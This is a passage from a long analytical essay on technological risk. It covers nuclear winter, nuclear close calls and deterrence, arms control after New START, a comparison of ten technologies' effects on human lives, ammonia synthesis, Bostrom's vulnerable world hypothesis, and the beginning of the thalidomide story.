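The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons. In the largest nuclear war modelled, the air over farmland cools by up to 14.8°C, and the calories from the main crops fall by around 90% within three or four years. About four in five people starve, based on the 2010 population of 6.7 billion.

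Much of this toll depends on how people behave afterwards. Xia and colleagues assume that international food trade stops and that people eat all stored food in the first year. They leave out greenhouses, hardier crops and emergency foods such as seaweed. In their most optimistic variant, people share food equally across the world, waste none at home and eat all the crops they now feed to livestock. There would then be enough food for everyone even after the largest war between India and Pakistan, which would otherwise starve 2.5 billion people. Such cooperation is hard to imagine straight after a nuclear war. The model also omits things that would make the famine worse, including shortages of fuel and fertiliser.

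The largest scenario requires more warheads than all nine nuclear-armed states have ready on missiles and at air bases. They had 4,012 in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's summary of its yearbook. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, uses 2,000 warheads for a large war and describes a country firing about half its arsenal as more likely than it firing all of it. If the amount of soot shrank in proportion to the number of warheads, 2,000 would produce about 68 million tonnes, still well above the largest case for India and Pakistan. The amount would be smaller if most of the warheads hit missile silos in open country, and larger if attackers aimed first at the cities with the most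 to burn.

Scientists mainly disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares two research groups. Mills and colleagues, at universities and a civilian research centre, predicted a global nuclear winter after a regional war. Reisner and colleagues, at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, simulated the spread of the fire and found that far less soot reached the stratosphere, and none of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. But they based the amount of fuel on a suburb of Atlanta, and critics replied that the centre of a dense South Asian city contains much more fuel.

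Another weakness of the Los Alamos fire simulation was its dry air. When a real plume rises, its water vapour condenses and gives off heat, which drives the plume higher. Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps showed in 2022 that firestorm plumes need this extra heat to reach the stratosphere, and concluded that researchers shouldn't use dry simulations to study them. But moisture also forms rain, which removes soot, and the National Academies list this removal among the major unknowns.

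Forest fires have confirmed one prediction of the nuclear winter models. Smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 warmed in the sun and rose high into the stratosphere. But the larger of these fires sent up only about 20,000 tonnes of soot, 1/250 of the amount from the smallest war in the table. Burning cities also don't always produce firestorms. The atomic bombings caused one in Hiroshima but not in hilly Nagasaki.

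Scientists' views on nuclear winter tend to match their employers' interests. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, traces this division to the 1980s and argues that the weapons laboratories benefit from a strategy that keeps a first strike as an option, which makes little sense if the smoke would starve the attacker too. This resembles the lead industry's control of lead research. Unlike Kehoe, though, the Los Alamos scientists face well-funded opponents who publish freely, some of whom want disarmament. The lack of moisture in the simulation is a flaw regardless of who paid for it. Ross expects a United Nations panel to report on the question in 2027.

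We can make a rough estimate of the risk before that report comes out. Suppose a sceptic gives Xia's estimate of 5.3 billion deaths from famine a one in five chance of being right, and otherwise expects only the 360 million direct deaths. The expected toll of a war between the United States and Russia is then 360 million + 0.2 × 5.3 billion, or about 1.4 billion. Three-quarters of that toll comes from the famine the sceptic thinks unlikely, so an estimate based only on the most likely outcome would leave it out.

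Even Xia's largest estimate falls short of human extinction, with more than a billion people surviving and Australia and New Zealand the least affected. It is much harder to say whether the survivors could rebuild, and therefore whether a nuclear war would be an existential catastrophe.

### Three close calls

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. Their crews didn't know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine was hot, short of air and out of contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, who was on board, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine brigade, happened to be sailing on B-59 and helped calm him. Other officers remembered the episode differently, and some doubted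 that Savitsky had come close to firing.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. A training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighter planes took off, but officers checked the satellite and radar data directly, saw no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes.

The third alarm was Soviet. On 26 September 1983 a new satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. Ground radar picked up nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm. Petrov had no power to launch missiles, and his superiors might well have waited for radar to confirm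 the attack whatever he told them, so the popular claim that he saved the world may be too strong.

A defender of the safeguards could count all three as successes. That is most convincing for 1979, when separate sensors existed so that one faulty system couldn't start a war. In 1962 much depended on which officer was aboard, and relying on that kind of luck often enough will eventually lead to war. If ten incidents each had a 5% chance of leading to war, the chance of getting through all of them would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Historians can't measure the actual chance for each incident, and a figure much lower than 5% would also fit the evidence.

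Close calls have continued since the Cold War. During a brief conflict with Pakistan in May 2025, India attacked air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, according to SIPRI, although both governments took steps to avoid escalation.

### What 81 quiet years show

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, but this is weaker evidence of a small risk than people tend to think. If the chance of nuclear war were a constant 1% a year, the chance of 81 years without one would be 0.99⁸¹, or 44%. At 0.1% a year, it would be 0.999⁸¹, or 92%. Going 81 years without a nuclear war is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower rate, so someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now favour the lower one by about two to one.

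Over the next century, a 1% annual risk of nuclear war adds up to a 63% chance, and a 0.1% annual risk adds up to a 10% chance. With an expected toll of 1.4 billion deaths per war, that means 14 million expected deaths a year at the higher rate and 1.4 million at the lower.

The record is much better evidence against very high rates. At 5% a year, the chance of 81 years without a nuclear war would have been only 1.6%, so this record is nearly 60 times as likely at 0.1% a year as at 5%. It counts strongly against any prediction from the 1950s or the 1980s that nuclear war was almost certain within a couple of decades, but it does not refute a current estimate of 1% a year.

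These calculations also depend on the starting date. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, so two nuclear-armed enemies have existed for 77 years, not 81. India and Pakistan have faced each other openly as nuclear powers only since 1998. If the risk of nuclear war between them were 1% a year, they would have a 75% chance of avoiding one for 28 years, so their record is even weaker evidence about the annual risk.

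A constant rate is a simplification too. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. The lower figure is about the same as the total risk over 40 years at 1% a year. If he was right, most of the danger since 1945 came in a few weeks of crisis, and an average over quiet years would be a poor guide to the risk in the next one.

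### When only survivors can check the record

Another reason to distrust a record without nuclear war is that only survivors can examine it. If every nuclear war killed everyone, anybody looking back would see no past nuclear war, whether the yearly risk had been 0.1% or 10%. Some philosophers therefore argue that, in that case, we could infer nothing about the risk from our survival. The problem is a form of survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from cases that could be seen only because they turned out well.

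If a nuclear war would leave survivors, the quiet record is weaker evidence of a low risk, but it is still evidence. Suppose one person in five would survive. At 1% a year, 44 of every 100 possible histories are quiet and 56 contain a war, but those 56 hold only as many people as 11 quiet ones. So 44 out of 55, or 80%, of the people looking back would see a quiet record. At 0.1% a year, 98% would. The quiet record then favours the lower rate by only 1.2 to one instead of two to one.

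Philosophers disagree about whether this correction is right. A history with few survivors was also less likely to contain the person asking the question, and on some views that exactly cancels the bias. But the dispute matters little for nuclear weapons. The record changes the estimate by only a factor of two, so correcting for the bias can't undo more than that. Most nuclear wars would also leave most people alive. The smallest war in Xia's table kills about 4% of humanity. A single bomb on a city would leave nearly everyone alive, so the absence of such a bombing since 1945 is sound evidence about the risk of limited use.

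### Whether the weapons kept the peace

Nuclear weapons might still be worth their risk if they have prevented other wars. The great powers fought two world wars in 31 years and have not fought a third since. The classic explanation comes from Kenneth Waltz, an American political scientist, who argued that leaders often start wars because they expect to win with tolerable losses. If the other side can still destroy their cities after a first strike, no victory is worth having, and even a reckless government can see that. The theory fits the behaviour of the United States and the Soviet Union, which armed opposing sides in many wars but avoided sending their armies against each other.

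The exceptions include 1969, when Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border although both countries had the bomb, and 1999, when India and Pakistan fought over Kargil. Both conflicts stayed small, which defenders of deterrence can reasonably count as evidence for it. An objection that is harder to answer is that much else changed after 1945. Governments remembered the Second World War, western Europe grew rich and mostly democratic, and the two strongest states were fairly satisfied with their positions. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that these changes would have kept the peace without nuclear weapons.

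Bear Braumoeller, another political scientist, questioned whether there was a lasting peace to explain. In *Only the Dead* (2019) he tested the claim that war is in long-term decline and found little support for it. Enormous wars have always been rare, so long gaps between them are normal. If the chance of one starting is a constant 2% a year, or about one every 50 years, there is still a 19% chance of going 81 years without one. The gap would have to reach about 148 years before its probability fell below 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Aaron Clauset, using a different method, concluded in 2018 that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to stand out from the earlier pattern.

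Braumoeller also found no sign that wars have become less likely to grow. Death tolls vary so widely that a few wars account for most of the deaths, and nobody can tell at the start which small war will become one of them. By his measures, countries used force against one another less often after the Cold War ended, but not during it. This seems to count against deterrence, because the calmer period came as the superpowers were dismantling most of their warheads. Waltz could answer that deterrence prevents only the largest wars, and that a few hundred warheads are enough to do that.

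Braumoeller's argument shows that the absence of a third world war is weak evidence that deterrence works, though it doesn't show that deterrence fails. For the same reason, the absence of nuclear war is weak evidence that the weapons are safe. It is inconsistent to rely on one of these absences as evidence and dismiss the other.

We can still ask how low the risk of nuclear war must be for the weapons to be worth having. The Second World War killed about 70 million people. If nuclear weapons prevent one war of that size every 50 years, they save 1.4 million lives a year. If a nuclear war has an expected toll of 1.4 billion, the weapons break even at a yearly risk of 0.1%. An estimate more generous to the weapons scales the Second World War up to today's population. That gives about 250 million deaths, or 5 million lives saved a year, and a break-even risk of about 0.35%.

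Someone who thinks an annual risk of 0.1% is twice as likely as one of 1% has an average estimate of 0.4% a year, slightly above even the generous threshold. On these assumptions nuclear weapons are a bad bet, but fairly small changes to the inputs could reverse that conclusion. A person who is confident that the risk is 0.1% and accepts the generous figure should think that the weapons save more than three lives for every one they take.

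The comparison so far is between today's arsenals and none at all. Smaller arsenals might deter nearly as well while burning fewer cities if deterrence failed. China relied on a few hundred warheads or fewer for decades, and nobody invaded it. The best argument for having some nuclear weapons is therefore a poor argument for having thousands. (Nuclear power, which came from the same physics, could also have developed without large arsenals.)

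### After New START

The world had an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, down from around 70,000 in the mid-1980s. Russia and the United States own about 83% of the warheads now available for use. China has around 620 and is adding to them faster than any other country. If it had 1,000 by 2030, its stockpile would still be only about a quarter the size of Russia's or the United States', according to SIPRI.

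The Korea Herald's *Deployed nuclear warheads rise as NK expands arsenal* reports that the total number of warheads fell by 54 in a year, while the number deployed rose from 3,912 to 4,012. The total fell because Russia and the United States are still dismantling retired warheads, so it is a misleading guide to the trend. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads are on high alert on ballistic missiles. Keeping missiles ready to fire makes it harder for an enemy to destroy them first, but it also leaves less time to check an alarm like the one in 1979.

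New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Each side actually had about 1,700, because the treaty counted a bomber as one warhead however many it carried. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits. By the end, the treaty still limited the number of warheads but did little to help either side check them.

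President Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China, but China refused to take part. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense and that New START did not cover Russia's shorter-range weapons. Both gaps are real, but letting the treaty lapse did not limit China's weapons or Russia's shorter-range ones, and it ended the limits New START had set.

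Two days after New START expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the US and Russian governments talked. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Washington had declined to hold talks by the time the six months were up. SIPRI thinks both countries will probably deploy more warheads in the years ahead. Russia would mainly modernise its missiles so that each carries more warheads. The United States could load more warheads onto the launchers it already uses, bring empty launchers back into service or add new shorter-range weapons.

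This also makes the quiet record a less useful guide. For more than 50 of the 81 years, agreements of some kind limited the two largest arsenals. If those limits helped to prevent war, the risk is now higher than the record suggests. Even if they only reflected better relations, their disappearance is a bad sign.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should ever fight one. Reagan and Gorbachev had made the same declaration in 1985, two years before they agreed to eliminate a class of missiles. In the new declaration, the three leaders promise talks on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no date and don't mention cutting arsenals, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*.

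## Checking whether the bad cases are typical

Leaded petrol, CFCs and nuclear weapons are famous examples because of the harm they did or could do, so they can't show how often inventions go wrong. Someone who chose penicillin, spectacles and the bicycle instead could make technology look almost harmless. A fair sample would have to be chosen by a rule that doesn't depend on how the technologies turned out, and nobody has drawn such a sample from technology as a whole. Comparing the three cases with other major technologies still shows which effects are large.

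### Ten technologies compared

The table counts only human lives, so it leaves out pleasure, freedom, animals and lost IQ. The figures for cigarettes and road crashes come from the World Health Organization, and the asbestos figure comes from The Consilience Project's essay *Development in Progress*.

| Technology | Lives saved | Lives lost | Net effect on human lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | About 3 million a year since 1974 | Very few | Clearly positive |
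| Clean water and sewers | No agreed figure | Few | Positive, size unknown |
| Synthetic fertiliser | Feeds nearly half of humanity | Up to 0.7 million a year through air pollution | Positive, size unknown |
| Fossil fuels | No usable estimate | 1 to 9 million a year through air pollution | Depends on the alternative |
| Cars | No usable estimate | 1.2 million a year in crashes | Unknown |
| Cigarettes | None known | Over 7 million a year | Clearly negative |
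| Asbestos | No count of fires prevented | About 255,000 a year | Probably negative |
| Leaded petrol | None known | An unknown share of 0.9 to 5.5 million lead deaths a year | Negative |
| CFCs | Perhaps 24,000 a year, in refrigerators | Perhaps 13,000 a year at the peak | Depends on the use |
| Nuclear weapons | 0 to 5 million a year, if they prevent wars | About 12,000 a year so far; 1.4 to 14 million expected | Unknown |

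Vaccines are the only case with good figures for both benefits and harms. Shattock and colleagues estimate that vaccines have saved 154 million lives since 1974, not counting those saved by smallpox vaccination. Smallpox still killed around 2 million people a year in the late 1960s. The smallpox vaccine was one of the riskiest in wide use, and it killed about one in every million first-time recipients.

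The size of clean water's benefit is too uncertain to use, since researchers disagree about whether it did much to lower death rates even in American cities. The World Health Organization attributed 1.4 million deaths in 2019 to unsafe water and poor sanitation and hygiene. That is good evidence that pipes and sewers save lives, but it doesn't measure how many they have saved so far.

Even the deaths from fossil fuels are hard to count. McDuffie and colleagues (2021) attributed about 1 million deaths a year to air pollution from burning them, Lelieveld and colleagues (2023) 5.1 million, and Vohra and colleagues (2021) 8.7 million. The estimates differ mainly because the researchers made different assumptions about how the risk of death rises with the amount of fine dust people breathe. Nobody has a credible figure for the lives fossil fuels have saved, since they have powered hospitals, waterworks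 and vaccine factories along with almost everything else.

The net effect of fossil fuels also depends heavily on the date. In 1850 the alternatives to coal were mostly wood, muscle and water power, and a country that did without coal would probably have stayed poor. By 1980 a country could have generated its electricity from nuclear power instead. Markandya and Wilkinson (2007) estimated that in Europe coal kills about 25 people for every terawatt-hour of electricity, and nuclear power about 0.07. At those rates, a country that generated 100 terawatt-hours a year from coal instead of nuclear power had about 2,500 more deaths a year. Most of the harm from global warming is still to come, and the table doesn't include it.

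Cigarettes are the clearest failure. In the early 1880s James Bonsack's rolling machine could make about 120,000 a day, about as many as 40 skilled workers, and cigarettes became cheap enough to smoke all day. They now kill more than 7 million people a year, about 1.6 million of whom don't smoke. Smokers smoke roughly 5 trillion cigarettes a year, or about 700,000 for each death. Someone who smokes 20 a day for 50 years smokes 365,000, so that works out to about one death for every two lifelong smokers, which agrees with studies that followed smokers directly. Part of the pleasure smokers get from cigarettes is relief from a craving that cigarettes created.

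The table shows that leaded petrol is not the only failure, and that the largest benefits are at least as large as the largest harms. Adding up the rows would count some effects twice. Factories make most fertiliser with natural gas, so the people it feeds could also count in favour of fossil fuels, and the harm from leaded petrol could also count against cars. Nor is the share of positive rows a success rate for technology in general, because these ten technologies are well known because their effects were large.

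### Ammonia for food and for explosives

Plants need nitrogen to make protein. Air is 78% nitrogen, but the two atoms in each molecule hold together so tightly that plants can't use it. For most of history farmers relied on manure and on crops such as clover, whose roots house bacteria that can split the molecule. In the nineteenth century they also bought nitrate from Chile. Fritz Haber, a German chemist, demonstrated a way round this limit in 1909, and Carl Bosch, an engineer at the chemical company BASF, had it working in a factory by 1913:

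N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

When nitrogen and hydrogen pass over an iron catalyst at high pressure and several hundred degrees, some of the mixture turns into ammonia, which factories can make into fertiliser.

Manufacturers can also turn ammonia into nitric acid, the starting material for most explosives. When war broke out in 1914, the British navy cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate. BASF turned its ammonia over to munitions, which helped Germany fight on until 1918. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1955 that nobody could ever "separate the lions from the lambs" among techniques. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites this passage as a reason not to assume that faster science is good for humanity. Ammonia fits his description well, but petrol fits it badly because refiners could remove the lead without people having to give up their cars.

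*How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, by Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues (2008), has the best-known figures for both the benefits and the harms. They estimated that synthetic nitrogen fed 48% of the world's people in 2008, or about 3.2 billion. They also linked the process to between 100 and 150 million deaths in twentieth-century wars. The death figure is too weak to use as a net harm, because it covers deaths in armed conflicts generally. Without ammonia synthesis, armies could still have made explosives using Chilean nitrate or older, costlier ways of fixing nitrogen.

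The 48% figure has a similar problem. It measures how much of today's food depends on synthetic nitrogen, not how many people would have starved. Without synthetic nitrogen, people would have eaten less meat, ploughed up more forest and had fewer children. Sri Lanka provided a small test in 2021, when its government suddenly banned synthetic fertiliser. Rice output reportedly fell by about a fifth within six months, and the government lifted most of the ban before the end of the year. Farmers with years to prepare would have lost less. But Sri Lanka could import rice to cover the shortfall, which wouldn't be possible if the whole world lacked fertiliser.

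Most of the nitrogen fixed for fertiliser is never eaten. Galloway and Cowling (2002) found that of every 100 atoms, a vegetarian eats about 14 and a meat eater only 4. Much of the rest washes into rivers or escapes into the air. Nitrogen that reaches the sea feeds algae. When the algae die and sink, the bacteria that rot them use up the oxygen, so fish leave or suffocate. Diaz and Rosenberg (2008) counted more than 400 of these "dead zones", covering about 245,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of the United Kingdom. Ammonia in the air forms fine dust, and a 2015 study led by Jos Lelieveld attributed about 660,000 deaths a year to air pollution from farming, although much of that ammonia comes from manure.

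We can test the balance using assumptions unfavourable to fertiliser. Suppose we count all 150 million war deaths against it and add 660,000 deaths a year for 60 years, or another 40 million. Its benefit still exceeds its harm if about one in 17 of the 3.2 billion people it fed in 2008 would otherwise have died early. That would be true even if less meat, more farmland and smaller families had made up for nine-tenths of the missing food. The calculation leaves out climate change and the suffering of chickens fed on grain grown with synthetic nitrogen. Giving the chickens' suffering a high weight could reverse the result.

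### Three kinds of harm

The dead zones are a side effect. Neither the farmer nor the fertiliser company wants to kill fish, and neither pays for the damage. Lead in exhaust and chlorine in the stratosphere were the same kind of harm, and in each case the manufacturer could in principle have sold a harmless product that did the same job.

Explosives and cigarettes both kill people when used as their makers intended, though the victims of cigarettes are usually the smokers themselves. Redesign helps much less with this kind of harm, because an army needs its shells to hurt people. Better information may not help much either, since the people firing the shells know what they do, and most of those killed by cigarettes died after doctors had established the danger.

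Competition can also force people to adopt a technology they would rather do without. Suppose arming uses up 3 units of a country's resources, and an armed country can take 8 from an unarmed neighbour. If the neighbour is unarmed, a country gains 5 by arming and nothing by staying unarmed. If the neighbour is armed, it loses 3 by arming and 8 by staying unarmed. Arming is better either way, so both countries arm, and each ends up 3 units worse off than if neither had. Neither can avoid this alone, even if both understand it.

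The Consilience Project makes the related argument that when one side gains at another's expense, the loser has a motive to retaliate, so a contest that seemed only to move wealth around ends up destroying some of it. It also argues that groups that refuse powerful technologies tend to lose out to groups that accept them. This is persuasive about weapons, but among farmers the same pressure often helps everyone else. Once most farmers use fertiliser, grain gets cheaper. A farmer who refuses may go out of business, but people who buy bread are better off.

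### Is ignorance the rule?

The Consilience Project also makes the broader claim that people are naive about the full effects of a technology "more often than not", and that harm is the norm in how people now develop technology. Besides leaded petrol, it cites asbestos, the pesticide DDT, the painkiller Vioxx and thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that killed or deformed thousands of babies.

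These cases were chosen because they went wrong, so they can't show what usually happens. The essay's answer is that they aren't outliers, only easier to see, because most harms, like those of leaded petrol, are slow and hard to trace to a source. But life expectancy has risen, and it counts deaths whether or not anyone has traced their cause, so hidden harms are more likely to be reducing things such as intelligence or fertility than shortening lives.

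New medicines come closer to a fair sample. Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2001 and 2010, a group defined by date rather than outcome. For 71 of them (32%), regulators later issued a serious warning or safety notice, or the drug left the market because of a safety problem. Only three drugs were withdrawn. Experts had often missed something important, but it was rarely bad enough to end sales. However, drugs are tested far more than most products, so a new solvent or plastic would probably bring worse surprises.

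The best-known evidence on the optimistic side is William Nordhaus's estimate, cited by Andreessen, that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value they created. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), Nordhaus compared productivity growth with changes in profits and prices between 1948 and 2001. If innovators had kept most of the value, profits would have soared as productivity grew, but instead prices fell relative to costs.

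An invented example shows how the share can be so small. A firm finds a cheaper way to make lamps, which saves $200 million a year. It keeps $20 million of that in the first year, and its share shrinks by a fifth every year as rivals copy the method. Over 25 years, its profits from the idea add up to about $100 million, while the total saving is $5 billion. The firm has kept 2%, and its customers have most of the rest.

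Nordhaus's estimate is good evidence that inventions normally bring large benefits to people other than the inventor. But he measured value through markets, and by that method Bonsack's machine was a highly valuable innovation, because it made cigarettes cheaper to produce and smokers received most of the saving. A firm that expects to keep only $2 of every $100 of benefit will also go ahead for that $2 even if bystanders suffer $150 of harm that it doesn't have to pay for.

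The Consilience Project may well be right that people who introduce a technology seldom know all its effects, but the effects they miss can include benefits. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899 as a painkiller, and it took most of a century for trials to establish that it helps prevent second heart attacks. So even if technologies surprise us more often than not, most of the surprises could be good.

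### When the average misleads

Even a fair sample with an excellent average might not be reassuring, because it may miss the few extreme outcomes that dominate the total. Suppose 999 inventions in every 1,000 are worth +10 and the other one is worth −20,000, for a true average of about −10. Someone who has seen only 100 inventions has about a 90% chance of having seen no bad ones, in which case they will calculate an average of +10.

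Extreme cases can also be good, and fertiliser has probably done more good than thousands of ordinary inventions. But people can go on inventing after a great invention and not after an existential catastrophe, so the harm of a catastrophe includes the loss of all the good inventions that would have come later.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compared invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls, most of them white and none black. Bostrom puts this down to luck, because nobody was checking the colour beforehand.

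Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes". Leo Szilard, Einstein's partner in designing a safer refrigerator, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only some glass, some metal and a battery. Szilard couldn't have persuaded colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and anyone he told might have leaked it. A ban on physics would have led physicists to guess the reason. In Bostrom's optimistic version, governments might have tried to confiscate all glass and batteries after a few cities had been destroyed, using informers and executions to enforce the ban.

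The argument holds even if very few people are destructive. If one person in a million would use such a bomb, there would be 8,000 such people in a world of 8 billion, which has only around 600 cities with more than a million inhabitants. There was also no obvious reason in 1933 to expect bombs to be expensive. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 if bought as electricity.

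Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By that he means a world where states can't reliably stop individuals from carrying out illegal acts, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is well short of extinction, and the larger war between India and Pakistan that Xia and colleagues modelled would easily pass it.

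Bostrom calls easy nukes a Type-1 vulnerability, in which mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people could cause it. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating. His example is a Cold War in which each side could track the other's missile submarines. Either side could then have destroyed the other's ability to retaliate by firing first, and mutual fear might have pushed both towards war. In a Type-2b vulnerability, the small side effects of many people's actions add up to devastation. If the climate had been several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, ordinary driving and heating could have led to 15°C or 20°C of warming.

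Type 0 is an accident in which even careful, cooperative people go ahead because they have missed a hidden danger. Before the first nuclear test, scientists at Los Alamos checked whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it couldn't. In 1954 American scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb would yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not add to the explosion. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that the mistake was in the second calculation and not the first.

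### Objections to the urn

Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs, planes or computers. It is fair to ask for such data from anyone who says the danger is already growing, but the lack of it is weaker evidence against a sudden jump. In 1944, a chart of the most destructive bomb available over time would have given little warning of the atomic bomb a year later. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had long experience with weapons, had insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off.

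Another reason for doubt is that if a simple recipe could wreck the world, somebody or something would have stumbled on it by now. Nielsen accepts this for things that happen by chance, but points out that researchers search deliberately. Water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that chance has produced almost none of them in billions of years, but a chemist who understands water can go straight to the unusual ones. He imagines a planet with magnesium sand under a carbon dioxide atmosphere, where nobody has ever seen a fire. Its inhabitants would have every reason to feel safe until they learned enough chemistry to make a hot spark and a little oxygen, which could set the sand burning across the planet. He calls the view that such recipes almost certainly don't exist the "Friendly World Hypothesis", and he no longer takes it for granted.

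*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay written for a criticism contest, objects to the urn analogy because real technologies change how dangerous others are, while each ball in a simple urn keeps its colour. Cheap vaccines and better protective masks, for example, would make an engineered virus less deadly. The essay argues that if every black ball has an antidote, people should draw many balls at once, because the antidote is then more likely to arrive before the danger or at the same time.

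The logic is sound, but the gain may be small. If the urn holds 100 balls, one black and one its antidote, people who draw one ball at a time get the antidote first half the time. If they draw ten at a time, they have a 9% chance of getting both together, which raises their chance of safety to only about 55%. They would have to draw 50 at a time to raise it to about 75%.

Speed could help more. If the antidote normally comes 20 years after the danger, and each year in between carries a 5% risk of disaster, the chance of avoiding disaster is 36%. Doubling the pace of research cuts the wait to 10 years and raises the chance to 60%. But this works only if everything that protects people speeds up together. Thirteen years passed between Molina and Rowland's paper and the Montreal Protocol, and faster chemistry would not necessarily have sped up the negotiations. Some dangers may also have no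 antidote. Bostrom suspects that no adequate defence against nuclear weapons is possible.

Bostrom prefers to change the order of invention by slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, he says researchers should leave laser enrichment of uranium alone, because slightly cheaper nuclear power isn't worth making bombs easier to build. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* replies that General Electric and Hitachi would obey a ban and North Korea would not, so a ban might mostly stop the peaceful uses. That is a good reason to doubt bans that nobody can enforce, but it does little to justify a scientist publishing the method.

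The fiercest dispute is over Bostrom's general remedy, which is extremely effective policing within states and a world authority strong enough to control those states. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software monitors the recordings, and officers step in when it flags something. At $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1% of world output. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* objects that states caused most of the deadliest events in history. A world government with these powers would have to suppress resistance to survive, and if 15% of people resisted, killing them would meet Bostrom's definition of devastation.

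A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* replied that Bostrom calls universal surveillance necessary only if there is a biological black ball that would let one person kill billions. The commenter is right about that passage, and Bostrom also concedes that a captured world government might never give up power. But he argues elsewhere in the paper that the warning could be as short as hours or days, so the system might have to exist before anyone knew whether it was needed. People would then certainly lose some privacy, and accept some added risk of tyranny, to insure against a danger whose probability nobody can estimate.

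One can take the urn seriously and still reject that bargain. Bostrom suggests narrower steps, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. These steps restrict freedom far less, but they protect only against dangers people have already thought of.

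## What decided whether a harmful technology was stopped

People usually discover that a technology is harmful after they already depend on it, and the time they then take to stop it varies widely. Thalidomide, a sedative that deformed babies, left the West German market eleven months after the first published warning from a British doctor. Asbestos, a fireproof mineral whose dust scars the lungs and causes cancer, stayed legal in Britain for a century after a factory inspector reported its effects.

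### Thalidomide and Frances Kelsey

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in October 1957. Its main attraction was that even huge doses didn't kill laboratory animals, whereas people often died from overdoses of barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills of the time. Germans could buy it without a prescription, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. In December 1960 the *British Medical Journal* printed a letter from Leslie Florence, a Scottish doctor, whose patients had numb and tingling hands and feet after taking the drug for months.

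By then an American company, Richardson-Merrell, had applied to sell it in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), handled the application. Under the law of the time, a drug could go on sale if the agency raised no objection within 60 days. Kelsey thought the company's clinical reports read more like testimonials than studies. Each time she declared the application incomplete, the company had to resubmit it and the 60 days started again. The company contacted the agency about 50 times to press for a decision. After reading Florence's letter, she asked for evidence about nerve damage, and in May 1961 she asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy.

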